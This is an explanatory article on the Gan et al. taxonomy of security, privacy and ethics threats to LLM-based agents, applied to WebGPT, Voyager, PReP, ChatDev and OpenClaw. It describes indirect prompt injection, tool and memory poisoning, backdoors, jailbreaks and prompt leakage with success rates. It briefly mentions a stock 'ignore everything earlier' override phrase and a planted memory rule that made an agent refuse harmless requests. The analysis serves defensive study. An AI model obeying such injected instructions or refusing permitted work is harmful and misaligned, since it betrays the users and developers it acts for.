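# The Gan et al. (2024) Taxonomy of Security, Privacy and Ethics Threats to LLM-Based Agents

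## What the survey is and how it describes an agent

*Navigating the Risks* is a survey of threats to LLM-based agents, meaning software in which a large language model (LLM) decides what to do and acts through tools, memory or other agents. Yuyou Gan, Yong Yang and eleven colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University in China, posted it as a preprint in November 2024. In 2026, the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* published a version with a new abstract and a slightly different title.

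Gan et al. wanted to bring scattered research on attacks and defences into one scheme. For each threat, they review how attackers have proceeded, what defenders have tried, and where both bodies of work fall short. They then apply the scheme to four existing agents and propose further research. Earlier taxonomies sort threats by the part of the agent or the stage of its work, and so, they argue, misplace any threat that crosses several parts or stages. They instead sort threats by source and by the kind of harm they do.

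In an LLM-based agent, the model's text may be a decision to search a database or send a message. The surrounding software carries out that decision and returns the result to the model, whereas a chatbot shows the text to the user and waits. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by the model's role as its central decision-maker. The agent selects and carries out actions toward a goal, and uses what it observes to choose the next action.

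### One request through four modules

In the preprint, Gan and colleagues divide an agent into four modules: input, decision, external entities and output. An example shows what each module does. A clerk at a kitchenware shop gives an agent a photograph of a broken kettle and asks it to check whether the customer can still get a refund and, if so, to write to the customer.

The input module prepares the photograph and the message for the model. The model also receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for the agent and is normally hidden from users. In this example, the system prompt might name the shop and set the largest refund the agent may grant. System prompts let a developer adapt a general-purpose model to a particular job without much retraining, which makes them worth stealing. Gan and colleagues treat prompt leaking as a separate threat, partly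 because it infringes the owner's intellectual property.

In the decision module, the language model interprets the clerk's request and plans to find the date of purchase, look up the refund rules, compare the two and write the letter. Some agents divide this work among several models. Gan and colleagues point out that these models may differ in how well they resist attack, while the defences covered in the survey protect one model at a time.

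The plan requires facts the model does not have, so the agent turns to external entities. It can get the refund rules by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents and the agent gives them to the model with the question. For the date of purchase, it needs a connection to the shop's order database. Many agents now make such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic released MCP in the same month the preprint appeared, too late for the survey to cover it. Whatever the agent fetches goes back to the decision module, which may then request more.

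Finally the output module delivers the result: an answer for the clerk and a letter to the customer.

The same example shows why a threat can be hard to assign to one module. Suppose the customer has typed a sentence into the order's notes field that tells any software reading it to refund double the price. The sentence comes in from an external entity, changes the plan in the decision module and causes harm when the letter is sent. The threat could therefore go in three places in a taxonomy organized by module, with no rule for choosing among them.

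Extra modules sometimes hinder the attacker. Model extraction, in which someone copies a model's abilities by sending it many queries and studying the answers, becomes harder when other software processes the inputs or outputs. Gan and colleagues give WebGPT and HuggingGPT as examples. WebGPT, a question-answering agent that browses the web, gives its model search results as well as the user's question, so the attacker does not control the whole input. HuggingGPT calls on other models to do parts of a job, so the final output includes their work too.

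### The six key features

Gan and colleagues use the modules to describe how an agent is put together. They also list six key features that distinguish an agent from a language model on its own, and they use these features to show where researchers have studied each threat.

An *LLM-based controller* is a language model that does the agent's understanding and planning, so anything that fools the model can misdirect the whole agent. Many agents also share a controller. The research agents Voyager, PReP and ChatDev, for example, all run on ChatGPT. Gan and colleagues warn that an attacker who stole part of such a commercial model might use it to prepare attacks on every agent that depends on it. Carlini and colleagues had already extracted the last layer of a commercial model, but according to the preprint, nobody had studied how such a theft would affect the agents built on the model.

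An agent with *multi-modal inputs and outputs* handles images, sound or other material besides text. The clerk's photograph is one such input, and an attacker can hide something in a picture that a person would miss. The preprint describes how Shayegani and colleagues adjusted harmless-looking images until the model's internal representation of them matched that of a malicious trigger. In 2024, the most advanced model-level defence that Gan and colleagues knew of against deliberately distorted inputs worked only on language tasks.

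*Multi-source inputs* are perhaps the biggest difference between agents and ordinary chatbots. The model's input comes from the developer, the user, documents, memory and tool replies. It all arrives as one sequence, with no reliable marker of who is entitled to give instructions. Someone with no account on the system can therefore give the model instructions by editing a web page or, as in the refund case, filling in an order form. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Several of the defences in the preprint try to restore the distinction between sources. Hines and colleagues mark text so that the model can tell where it came from, and Wallace and colleagues train the model to give some instructions priority over others.

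Most agents need more than one exchange with the user or their environment to finish a task, which the survey calls *multi-round interaction*. An attacker with several rounds can gradually push the result off course. Attackers can also target the conversation history. Researchers have used forged chat logs to mislead models about their earlier exchanges with the user.

The *memory mechanism* stores information, either as a record of past work or as a database from which the agent retrieves documents. An entry that an attacker plants in the shop's document collection today may affect refunds weeks later, requested by people who have never had contact with the attacker. Gan and colleagues cite work in which researchers took over a model's task by contaminating a RAG database. They also see an unused opportunity for defenders, since an agent could store signs of past attacks and recognise them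 when they recur.

*Tool invocation* is the ability to call other programs, such as a search engine or a payment service. A tool can return hostile text to the model, and a misled model can do harm through the tool. A chatbot misled by the note in the order form would only write something wrong about a double refund, but an agent with access to the payment system may pay the refund.

These features overlap. The RAG database in the example is both part of the agent's memory and one of its input sources, and if the agent reaches it through a search program, it also involves tool invocation. The overlap isn't a problem because Gan and colleagues label each threat with every feature that applies. Goal hijacking, in which an attacker makes the model pursue the attacker's aim instead of its assigned task, is labeled with all six features, while model extraction is labeled only with the controller.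 A label means that a feature may play a part in a threat, but it doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much harm it would do.

### How the authors chose their papers

Gan and colleagues drew their material from top conferences and highly cited papers on the preprint server arXiv. They don't give their search terms or say how many papers they found or kept. So when the survey reports little work on a threat, readers can't tell whether little existed or the authors missed it. Selecting by citations also favours older papers, because papers on new attacks have had little time to be cited.

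Later surveys of agents are more open about this. The search behind *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covered four named databases with listed terms, from January 2021 to April 2026. Ge and colleagues, who study how developers build agents as well as how attackers break them, report the number of papers at each step: 5,354 records screened, 4,922 with a readable full text, 1,549 within scope, and 355 in the main analysis. Two authors screened the candidates independently. Later checks still found 25 published or accepted studies outside that selection, but a protocol of this kind lets readers see roughly where a survey's gaps are.

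The figures from Ge and colleagues also show roughly how fast the field has moved, since 326 of their 355 papers date from 2025 or 2026, after the preprint appeared. Security research may not have grown as fast as research on agent engineering, but a selection that ended in 2024 must lack a good deal of what people now know about attacks on agents.

The two papers also differ in what they count as research on agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) excludes studies of a language model on its own, even where the same attack could in theory work on an agent. It includes studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its safety rules forbid) or model extraction only if the attack involves something specific to agents, such as planning, stored memory or tool use. Gan and colleagues use much broader criteria. Their review of model extraction draws on experiments with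 BERT, an early language model that is small by today's standards, and on attacks against parts of commercial models. They acknowledge that this work has not dealt with the other modules of an agent.

There is a case for including the known weaknesses of language models, since an agent's controller is a language model. But a threat's inclusion in the survey does not prove that anyone has carried out that attack on a working agent.

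### The preprint and the journal version

Ge and colleagues date the journal article to May 2026. Its title has "security and privacy threats" instead of the preprint's "security, privacy, and ethics threats". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) cites it by the shorter title.

The new abstract places the subject within software engineering. Gan and colleagues now introduce agents as participants in software work that write code, produce tests and operate tools, and they follow threats across the software lifecycle, from specification and design to maintenance. The taxonomy is still based on sources and impacts, and there are still six features. The four case studies cover web search, gaming, navigation and software development, as the four agents in the preprint did.

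The abstract adds a basis for the features, describing them as "grounded in information-flow and control-flow properties". Information flow concerns which data can reach which part of a program, and control flow concerns what determines the program's next step. The 2024 list fits this description fairly well. Multi-source inputs and memory mainly affect what reaches the model, and tool invocation mainly affects what the agent does next. But the abstract does not name the six features, so it is unclear whether the list changed or only its justification.

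It is unclear whether the 2026 article still covers ethics. Its title drops the word, which might mean that ethical harms were removed from the taxonomy. But the preprint's abstract mentioned only security and privacy threats, even though its taxonomy included ethics. Singh and colleagues cite the 2026 article and describe the survey as dealing with ethical concerns, but in a passing sentence that also covers another survey.

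At least some later work still relies on the preprint. Ge and colleagues note that they assessed the survey from its first preprint version and had not yet compared it with the journal article. Anyone citing the six features, or a threat's place in the table, would do well to specify the version.

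## How to place a threat in the table

A language model gives each possible output y a probability P(y | x, θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. If an output does harm, the cause must lie in x, in θ or in the two together. Gan and colleagues therefore make the source of a threat the first axis of their table.

Gan et al. call a threat a *problematic input* when the attacker cannot change the model and works only through what the model reads. With a *model flaw*, the inputs are benign and the model's own defects cause the harm. A *combined threat* needs both a weakness in the model and an input designed to exploit it. The note in the kitchenware shop's order form reaches the model as input, so it has only one place here, although it could go in three places in a taxonomy organized by module.

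The other axis is impact. *Security/safety* covers incorrect outputs, meaning those that are false or don't meet the developer's or user's needs. *Privacy* covers leaks. *Ethics* covers outputs that aren't incorrect but raise concerns such as unfairness. Almost any misbehaviour fails to meet somebody's needs, so a strict reader would put very little under ethics.

### Questions to ask in order

Gan and colleagues define these categories but give no procedure for applying them. The order below is an addition, not part of the survey.

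1. Could the harm happen with ordinary inputs from honest people? If so, the source is the model.
2. If the harm takes an attacker, does the attack depend on something specific that someone planted in the model or that the model stored in training, such as a hidden trigger or a memorized phone number? If so, the threat is combined. If not, the source is the inputs.
3. What does the threat harm? If it exposes confidential information, the impact is privacy. If it produces a false or unwanted output or action, the impact is security/safety. If the output is acceptable on both counts but unfair, the impact is ethics.

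An attacker can exploit almost any flaw, so it helps to check first whether the problem also occurs when the input isn't malicious. An attacker might provoke a hallucination, but models also produce made-up facts for people who ask in good faith, so hallucination is a model flaw.

### The ten threats

Gan and colleagues state the impact in words for adversarial examples, prompt leakage and bias. The table marks the other impacts as inferred, from the definitions or from captions in the survey. Readers should check an inferred impact against the survey's overview diagram before citing it.

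| Threat | How it works | Source | Impact | Main defences in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A small change to an input, which keeps its meaning, makes the model misread it | Inputs | Security/safety | Detecting or cleaning altered inputs; training the model to withstand them |
| Goal hijacking | Text or other input makes the model pursue the attacker's aim instead of its task | Inputs | Security/safety (inferred) | Marking where text came from; separating instructions from data; training the model to rank instructions; watching its internal activity for a change of task |
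| Prompt leakage | An attacker gets the model to reveal its system prompt, or reconstructs the prompt from outputs | Inputs | Privacy | Protective instructions; decoy prompts; watermarks that help prove theft |
| Model extraction | An attacker copies a model's abilities or parameters by studying its answers to many queries | Inputs | Privacy (inferred) | Watermarks in outputs that help prove theft |
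| Jailbreaking | An attacker gets the model to produce content that its safety rules forbid | Inputs | Ethics (inferred; security/safety also fits) | Detecting or rewording suspicious prompts; filtering responses; further safety training |
| Hallucination | The model produces content that conflicts with the facts, the request or its own earlier text | Model | Security/safety (inferred) | Better training data; changes to how the model picks words; retrieval; cross-checks between agents |
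| Memorization | The model stores training text so closely that it can repeat it | Model | Privacy (inferred) | None of its own; see privacy leakage |
| Bias | The model favours some groups over others | Model | Ethics | Filtering or adding training data; changing the training objective; rewriting outputs |
| Backdoor | A trigger sets off hidden behaviour that an attacker planted earlier | Combined | Security/safety (inferred) | Removing poisoned training data; cleaning inputs; checking actions, with tests in a sandbox |
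| Privacy leakage | Personal or other sensitive information escapes from training data or from material the agent is using | Combined | Privacy (inferred) | Limiting each record's influence on training (differential privacy); making the model forget data; removing duplicates; anonymizing or trimming what the agent receives |

Privacy is the least certain of the inferred impacts for model extraction, because a stolen model is a company's property rather than personal data. But Gan and colleagues count prompt leakage as a privacy threat even though it also takes the owner's intellectual property, and another survey, *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), also classes the exploitation of intellectual property under privacy. For jailbreaking, the definitions suggest security/safety, because an output that breaks the developer's rules is not what the developer needs, but the caption describes the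 result as "unethical output", which suggests ethics.

The defences aren't equally strong. A watermark on a model's outputs may help the owner prove a theft, but it doesn't prevent one. In 2024, Gan and colleagues found that researchers had barely explored ways to prevent the extraction of large models. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most work on defence dealt with injection attacks, with less on poisoning and extraction.

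Of the ten threats, adversarial examples have the most exact definition. Gan and colleagues write it as a search for the best change, δ*, to an input x:

δ* = arg min SemDis(x, x + δ), for δ in Δ,

subject to g(x + δ*) ≠ o (untargeted) or g(x + δ*) = t (targeted).

Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker, SemDis measures how far a change moves the input's meaning, and g is the model under attack. The attacker wants the change that alters the meaning least while still making the model give the wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than the original label o, while a targeted attack requires a particular label t. For example, a customer might alter the photograph of the kettle so slightly that the clerk notices nothing. The attack is untargeted if the customer only needs the agent to misidentify the kettle, and targeted if the agent must mistake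 it for a particular expensive kettle. According to Gan and colleagues, most attacks up to 2024 were untargeted and could not make a model give a chosen wrong answer to a question about a picture.

Adversarial examples must preserve the meaning of the input, which most goal hijacking does not do. The note in the order form, for instance, adds an instruction that anyone who opened the form could read and understand.

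### Where prompt injection goes

The table has no row for prompt injection. Gan and colleagues treat it mainly as goal hijacking, but they also discuss injected text as a way to extract a system prompt or jailbreak an agent. The rows for these three threats describe what the attacker makes the model do rather than how the attacker gets in, so classifying an injection requires knowing what the injected text was meant to do.

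Suppose a user asks a web-browsing agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel's page contains hidden text that sends the agent to a different booking site. An ordinary hotel page would not do this, so the harm requires an attacker. Because the attacker has only edited a page and has planted nothing in the model, the source is the inputs. The user wanted a comparison and got something else, so the impact is security/safety, and the threat is goal hijacking.

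Small changes to the example would move it to another row. If the hidden text gets the agent to reveal its system prompt, the threat is prompt leakage. If the attack works only because someone trained the model to react to a certain phrase, the threat is a backdoor. Gan and colleagues cite experiments in which triggers arrived in material the agent received from its environment. An observer who saw only the page and the agent's behaviour could not tell a backdoor from ordinary hijacking. Giving the same page to a clean copy of the model would help, since the redirection should fail if it depended on the backdoor.

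The impact can vary within a row as well. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests indirect prompt injection with 1,054 cases, made by combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. In each case the agent has already called a tool for the user, and the tool's reply contains the attacker's instruction, for example inside a product review. Thirty of the instructions are meant to do direct harm, such as transferring money, and they succeed if the agent's next step is to call the harmful tool. The other 32 are meant to steal data, and they succeed only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker. Gan and colleagues list this benchmark under goal hijacking, but more than half of its cases are attacks on privacy. It's better to record the impact of each attack than to copy it from the table.

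Gan and colleagues report that attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in nearly a quarter of these cases. The exact figure was 23.6% of valid outputs, with GPT-4 prompted to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The rate rose to 47.0% when Zhan and colleagues began the attacker's instruction with a stock phrase telling the model to ignore everything earlier. Without that phrase, a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use followed the attacker in only 6.6% of cases. The "quarter" therefore applies to one way of building an agent, on a model that is now long out of date.

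Tool poisoning, a later form of injection, is harder to place in the taxonomy. The attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads when it connects to the tool, before it calls anything. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MCPTox*, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 cases, they gave a model the descriptions of a server's genuine tools and of one poisoned tool, followed by an ordinary user request. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

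Across 20 model settings, the attacks' average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases. The most effective attacks left the user's request in place and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. More capable models were often more vulnerable. Qwen3-8b, for example, followed the attacker's instructions in 41.8% of cases with its reasoning mode on and in 14.0% with it off. Wang and colleagues recorded the calls the models proposed, so the figures don't show how many of those calls a deployed agent's other checks would have stopped. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

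Wang and colleagues call tool poisoning a specialized form of indirect prompt injection. *MCP-ITP* (2026) agrees, but also treats it as a separate and more challenging class of threat. Some evidence supports the separation. When Wang and colleagues moved instructions from InjecAgent into tool descriptions, the success rate on Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% or less. They suggest that an instruction in a tool's reply stands out because the model has just read it, whereas one in a description also has to specify when the model should act. This is a good reason to test for tool poisoning separately and to build defences for it. The source is still the same, because the attacker works only through text that the model reads, and the usual result is goal hijacking.

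Some papers use the term "tool poisoning" more broadly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts malicious code inside the tool itself. Such code can do damage even when the model has read nothing misleading and made a sensible decision. The table has no natural place for this attack because the fault lies in neither the model's input nor the model.

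### Border cases

Jailbreaking fits the definition of a combined threat almost word for word. Gan and colleagues describe it as exploiting vulnerabilities in the model and name insufficient safety alignment as its main cause. They cite Deng and colleagues, who found that safety measures mainly cover widely used languages such as English, and that harmful content was three times as likely in languages with little training data.

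The best argument for leaving jailbreaking under inputs is that every attack on a model exploits some weakness, including adversarial examples and injected instructions. If a general weakness were enough to make a threat combined, hardly anything would remain under inputs. The "combined" category is more useful when it is limited to attacks that need something specific inside the model, such as a planted trigger or a stored record. The drawback is that readers may take "inputs" to mean that the model plays no part, when better safety training is one of the main defences against jailbreaking.

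A plainer inconsistency is that the survey lists "model parameter manipulation" as a kind of jailbreak, which places it among threats from inputs. The attacker changes settings such as how the model samples its next word, but by definition an attacker who works through inputs cannot modify the model. The placement can be defended for sampling settings, since many services let users choose them with each request and the learned parameters stay the same. That defence doesn't cover an attacker who alters the learned parameters, θ, to remove a model's safety training. "Combined" is the closest fit for that attack if a harmful request must follow.

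The taxonomy lists poisoning a RAG database under both goal hijacking and backdoors. One backdoor example is *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which searches for an effective trigger phrase and then plants entries keyed to that phrase in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The search program compares texts as points in a space, and the phrase moves any request containing it into a small region near the planted entries. The attack outperformed four baseline methods in tests on three agents and required no model training.

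That last feature fits the taxonomy poorly, because Gan and colleagues define a backdoor as something an attacker embeds during training. Their choice still makes some sense because the attack, like a backdoor, lies dormant in the agent until the trigger arrives. An attacker may not need access to an agent's internal parts to poison its memory, although Kim and colleagues similarly assume such access. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put an instruction into a single tool reply and found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible to storing it and letting it affect later sessions.

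Database poisoning fits better under problematic inputs, since a planted entry can influence the model only when the agent retrieves it and passes it on as text. One can record it as goal hijacking unless it depends on a hidden trigger. If it does, one can follow the survey and call it a backdoor, with a note that the model itself is clean. The note helps whoever repairs the agent, because replacing the model would not remove the poisoned entries.

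The survey puts memorization under model flaws and training data leakage under combined threats, although the two are closely related. Training adjusts θ to make the training texts more probable. If one text becomes too probable, the model may repeat it word for word. Some memorization seems to be necessary for a model to generalize, so Gan and colleagues don't regard it as a threat in every case. Leakage occurs when the model's output exposes the memorized text. An attacker might generate a lot of text and pick out the passages that the model predicts unusually well, since models tend to fit their training data better than other text.

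This split is useful to developers, who can reduce memorization by removing duplicate texts before any attack. It works less well for accidental leaks, which Gan and colleagues acknowledge can happen. If an honest user asks an ordinary question and receives a stranger's phone number, the leak is a model flaw under the survey's definitions, because no one designed an input to exploit anything.

The same difficulty affects leaks from the agent's current material, such as a user's messages or a retrieved document. Gan and colleagues report that GPT-4 and ChatGPT revealed private information 39% and 57% of the time in situations where people would not. The figures come from Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), who built a four-level test in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*. At the lowest level, the model judges how sensitive people would consider ten kinds of information, such as health status, without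 any context. Higher levels add more complex situations, where the model may also have to work out what other people know or believe. The results are for 2023 models. They measure a model's judgement about what to share rather than its resistance to an attacker, so they are evidence of a model flaw, even though the survey cites them under combined threats. If a client tricked an agent into revealing another client's file, the file would be in the agent's context rather than in the model, and a strict reader would call the trick a problematic input. Gan and colleagues' placement is practical because someone checking an agent for leaks of personal data can find training data and current material in the same row.

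## How to assess a particular agent

Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent knows the agent and has to find the threats. Gan and colleagues do this for four agents in the preprint. They don't write out a procedure, but their case studies suggest three steps:

1. List which of the six key features the agent has, and in what form.
2. Look up the threats that researchers have studied in connection with each feature.
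3. Judge whether the agent's design raises each threat, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, compared with a language model on its own.

### The feature map

For the second step, the preprint has a map of threats and features. A tick means that Gan and colleagues found at least one paper connecting that threat to that feature.

| Threat | Controller | Multi-modal | Multi-source | Multi-round | Memory | Tools |
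|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Goal hijacking | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Prompt leakage | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Model extraction | ✓ | | | | | |
| Jailbreaking | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Hallucination | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Memorization | ✓ | | | | | |
| Bias | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Backdoor | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Privacy leakage | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |

Thirty-three of the 60 cells have a tick. Ten of those are in the controller column, because researchers had studied all ten threats in language models. Multi-round interaction has only three ticks, although most agents work in several rounds.

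A blank means only that Gan and colleagues found no paper, so the risk may still exist. Privacy leakage, for example, has no tick under tools, although InjecAgent's data-theft cases work through an agent's tools. Gan and colleagues also warn in their case study that a search tool can be a powerful way to extract private information.

Some blanks in the map look like mistakes. The text on privacy leakage lists three relevant features, including multi-source inputs, but the map has ticks for only two. Hallucination has no tick under multi-round interaction, although the preprint's list of key papers includes a hallucination benchmark labelled with that feature.

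The same list uses the abbreviation "MM" confusingly. Gan and colleagues define it as the memory mechanism, but also apply it to attacks on image generators and vision-language models, where it presumably means "multi-modal". A reader who took the label literally would connect adversarial examples with memory, which the map doesn't do. It's worth reading the survey's discussion of a threat before relying on a blank or a label.

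### WebGPT worked through

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes versions of GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model can search Bing, follow links, move around a page and quote passages. After browsing, it writes an answer from the quoted passages.

Gan and colleagues say WebGPT has all six features, but their own table lists only natural language under multi-modal inputs and outputs. They also count the web, which WebGPT searches through Bing, as an external database and therefore as memory. At each browsing step, the model's only record of earlier steps is a written summary. An attacker can therefore publish a web page for WebGPT to find, but can't plant a false memory in one user's session that will affect the next user.

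Gan and colleagues did not run attacks on WebGPT or the other three agents. They reasoned from each agent's design and from attacks on other systems, so their judgements need checking against what the agents' developers reported.

**Goal hijacking** becomes a greater threat because instructions can come from a web page as well as from the user, and WebGPT filters neither. A malicious page might send the agent to another page or put false claims into its answer. Gan and colleagues think multiple rounds of interaction add little to this threat, since a web page doesn't adapt to the model's replies. This seems right for a single page, but someone who controls several linked pages could still lead the agent from one to the next.

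A hijacker can do only limited damage, however, because WebGPT can't fill in forms and therefore can't edit Wikipedia, send a message or buy anything. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk of the model exploiting real-world side effects very low for the same reason.

The added search results make **model extraction** harder, and Gan and colleagues give two examples. One attack recovers part of a model by sending random prompts, and it needs varied outputs to work. WebGPT might answer many of those prompts with nearly the same apology for finding nothing. Another attack copies a model's coding ability from its answers. WebGPT's answers about code would mostly summarize web pages, so they would reveal less about what the model itself can do.

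Search and fine-tuning reduce some **hallucination**. Search gives the model facts newer than its training data, and fine-tuning teaches it to use the browser correctly. Neither removes errors that arise in decoding, the process of choosing each next word, which usually involves some randomness.

The developers' tests broadly support this judgement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The model still made mistakes when paraphrasing its sources, and some of the sources were bad. It answered one question with the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Retrieval can thus replace a model's own errors with errors from the web, a problem Gan and colleagues acknowledge in their general discussion of hallucination.

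An assessor should not mark the threat of **bias** as lower for WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT inherits GPT-3's biases, which influence what it searches for and how it combines the results. It also tends to accept the assumptions in a question. Gan and colleagues claim that WebGPT effectively addresses biases caused by its training data, but the reasons they give concern only hallucination.

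**Backdoors** are a greater risk because WebGPT needed extra training. Its developers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers, and a malicious contributor could have added bad examples to either set. **Privacy leakage** is also a greater risk, since a user could have the agent gather personal details from many websites and work out how they are connected.

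### What the other three agents add

Gan and colleagues discuss the remaining agents only where they differ from those already covered. The preprint's table for PReP, for example, therefore lists additions rather than giving a full assessment.

Voyager plays the video game Minecraft. It writes small programs, keeps them in a growing skill library and can reuse them in a new game world (*Voyager*, 2023). If players share the library, an attacker could plant a faulty program in it, along with a trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve it. Gan and colleagues also expect Voyager to hallucinate more than WebGPT, because Minecraft is a specialized subject and small errors matter more in code than in prose.

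Gan et al. (2024) rate model extraction as a greater threat for Voyager because it calls GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly. This is true in comparison with WebGPT, but an attacker could query those models without going through Voyager, so the agent adds little to the existing risk.

PReP, the subject of *Perceive, Reflect, and Plan* (2024), navigates a city by recognizing landmarks. Because it relies on street images, an attacker might stick a printed instruction on a building or place an object in view that triggers a backdoor in the image model. The test images came from Beijing and Shanghai, and Gan and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 hallucinates more about Eastern countries and in non-English settings.

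Gan et al. also warn of "bias" in PReP, meaning poor routes caused by missing information, such as traffic or roadworks. This doesn't match their definition of bias, because the cause is missing data rather than unfairness. A bad route is an incorrect output, so it belongs under security/safety.

ChatDev writes software through conversations between several agents with roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. A hostile instruction could spread from one agent to the rest and end with malicious code running on the user's computer. The preprint's feature table has "No" for ChatDev under tool invocation, but its case study describes ChatDev calling the system kernel to test code. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) confirm in *ChatDev* that the agents' prompts list external tools and that the tester works with feedback from running Python. An assessor who trusted the "No" would skip the tools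 column and could miss the agent's most serious risk.

ChatDev's memory design may slow an attack down. Its agents remember their whole conversation within a phase but pass only the finished solution to the next one, so a hostile instruction would have to end up in the design or the code to reach the next phase.

Gan and colleagues also argue that cooperation makes ChatDev more prone to hallucination, because agents can build on one another's mistakes. They accept that the agents' requests for more detail help, but think the overall effect is negative. Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, had tested something close to this. They scored software on completeness, whether it ran and how well it matched the request, and treated these scores as measures of hallucination in code. About 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system using the same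 model. When they removed the requests for detail, ChatDev's combined quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.31.

These results don't isolate the effect of having several agents, since the two systems differ in other ways. MetaGPT, another multi-agent system, did only slightly better than GPT-Engineer on the combined score. But the results don't support the claim that cooperation increased hallucination overall.

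### A current example: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It first appeared in November 2025 under another name and became popular early in 2026. Security researchers have studied it closely, so an assessor can use their findings as well as the design.

The agent has all six features. The user can choose which of several language models acts as the controller. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the agent accepts text, audio, images and video. It also reads web pages, files and tool replies, works in repeated rounds, keeps a long-term memory, and can run commands or control a browser.

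An agent with every feature matches all 33 ticks on the map, so the second step rules nothing out and the assessment depends on the third step.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated several relevant attacks on OpenClaw. In one, text hidden in a web page made the agent abandon the user's task and print the attacker's message. In another, a false rule planted in memory made it refuse harmless requests in later sessions. In a third, a malicious skill (an add-on that gives the agent a new ability) replaced a legitimate one. Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it would work.

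The judgements below are an application of the survey's method and don't come from Gan and colleagues.

| Threat | Compared with a model alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Probably higher | Strangers' images, audio and video may reach the model |
| Goal hijacking | Higher | Web pages, skills and memory can all carry instructions, as Deng and colleagues demonstrated |
| Prompt leakage | Probably higher | Hostile text has more ways in, and the agent has more ways to send text out |
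| Model extraction | Little changed | An attacker can often query the same model directly |
| Jailbreaking | More harmful if it succeeds | The agent can act on a forbidden request as well as answer it |
| Hallucination | Unclear | The agent can look facts up, but may also act on a mistake |
| Memorization | Unchanged | It arises when the model's developer trains it |
| Bias | Unknown | The security analyses don't measure it |
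| Backdoor | Higher | Skills and stored memories give attackers more places to hide a trigger |
| Privacy leakage | Higher | The agent can read private files and connect to services such as Gmail |

The choice of model matters less than one might hope. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tried 12 attack scenarios on a live copy of OpenClaw with four different models and concluded that the weaknesses were inherent in the agent's architecture. They also divided what the agent stores into capabilities, identity and knowledge, which an attacker can poison in different ways. The survey has a single memory feature that doesn't distinguish between the three.

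### What the six features miss

A tick for tool invocation doesn't show what an agent's tools can do or whose permissions they use. WebGPT and OpenClaw both get the tick, but WebGPT can search and follow links, while OpenClaw may be able to delete its user's files.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, define agents like OpenClaw by five properties. Three of them (tools, memory and a model that plans) resemble features in the survey. The other two are privileged execution, meaning the agent acts with real powers on a computer or cloud service, and third-party extensibility, meaning outsiders can add tools. Chen and colleagues list 16 systems, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. All have privileged execution, and all but one are at least partly open to third-party extensions.

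OpenClaw's skills show why extensions deserve separate attention. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's sharing site, and the agent can install skills by itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) points out. OpenClaw then treats a skill's instructions as trusted. The survey covers part of this problem, since hostile text in a skill is a problematic input and the warning about Voyager's shared libraries also applies to borrowed code in skills. But none of the six features prompts an assessor to ask who wrote or checked a skill.

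Many of OpenClaw's reported flaws have even less to do with the model. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026:

| Where the flaw lies | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
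| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Link between the model's decisions and its tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container meant to isolate the agent's actions | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Material the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

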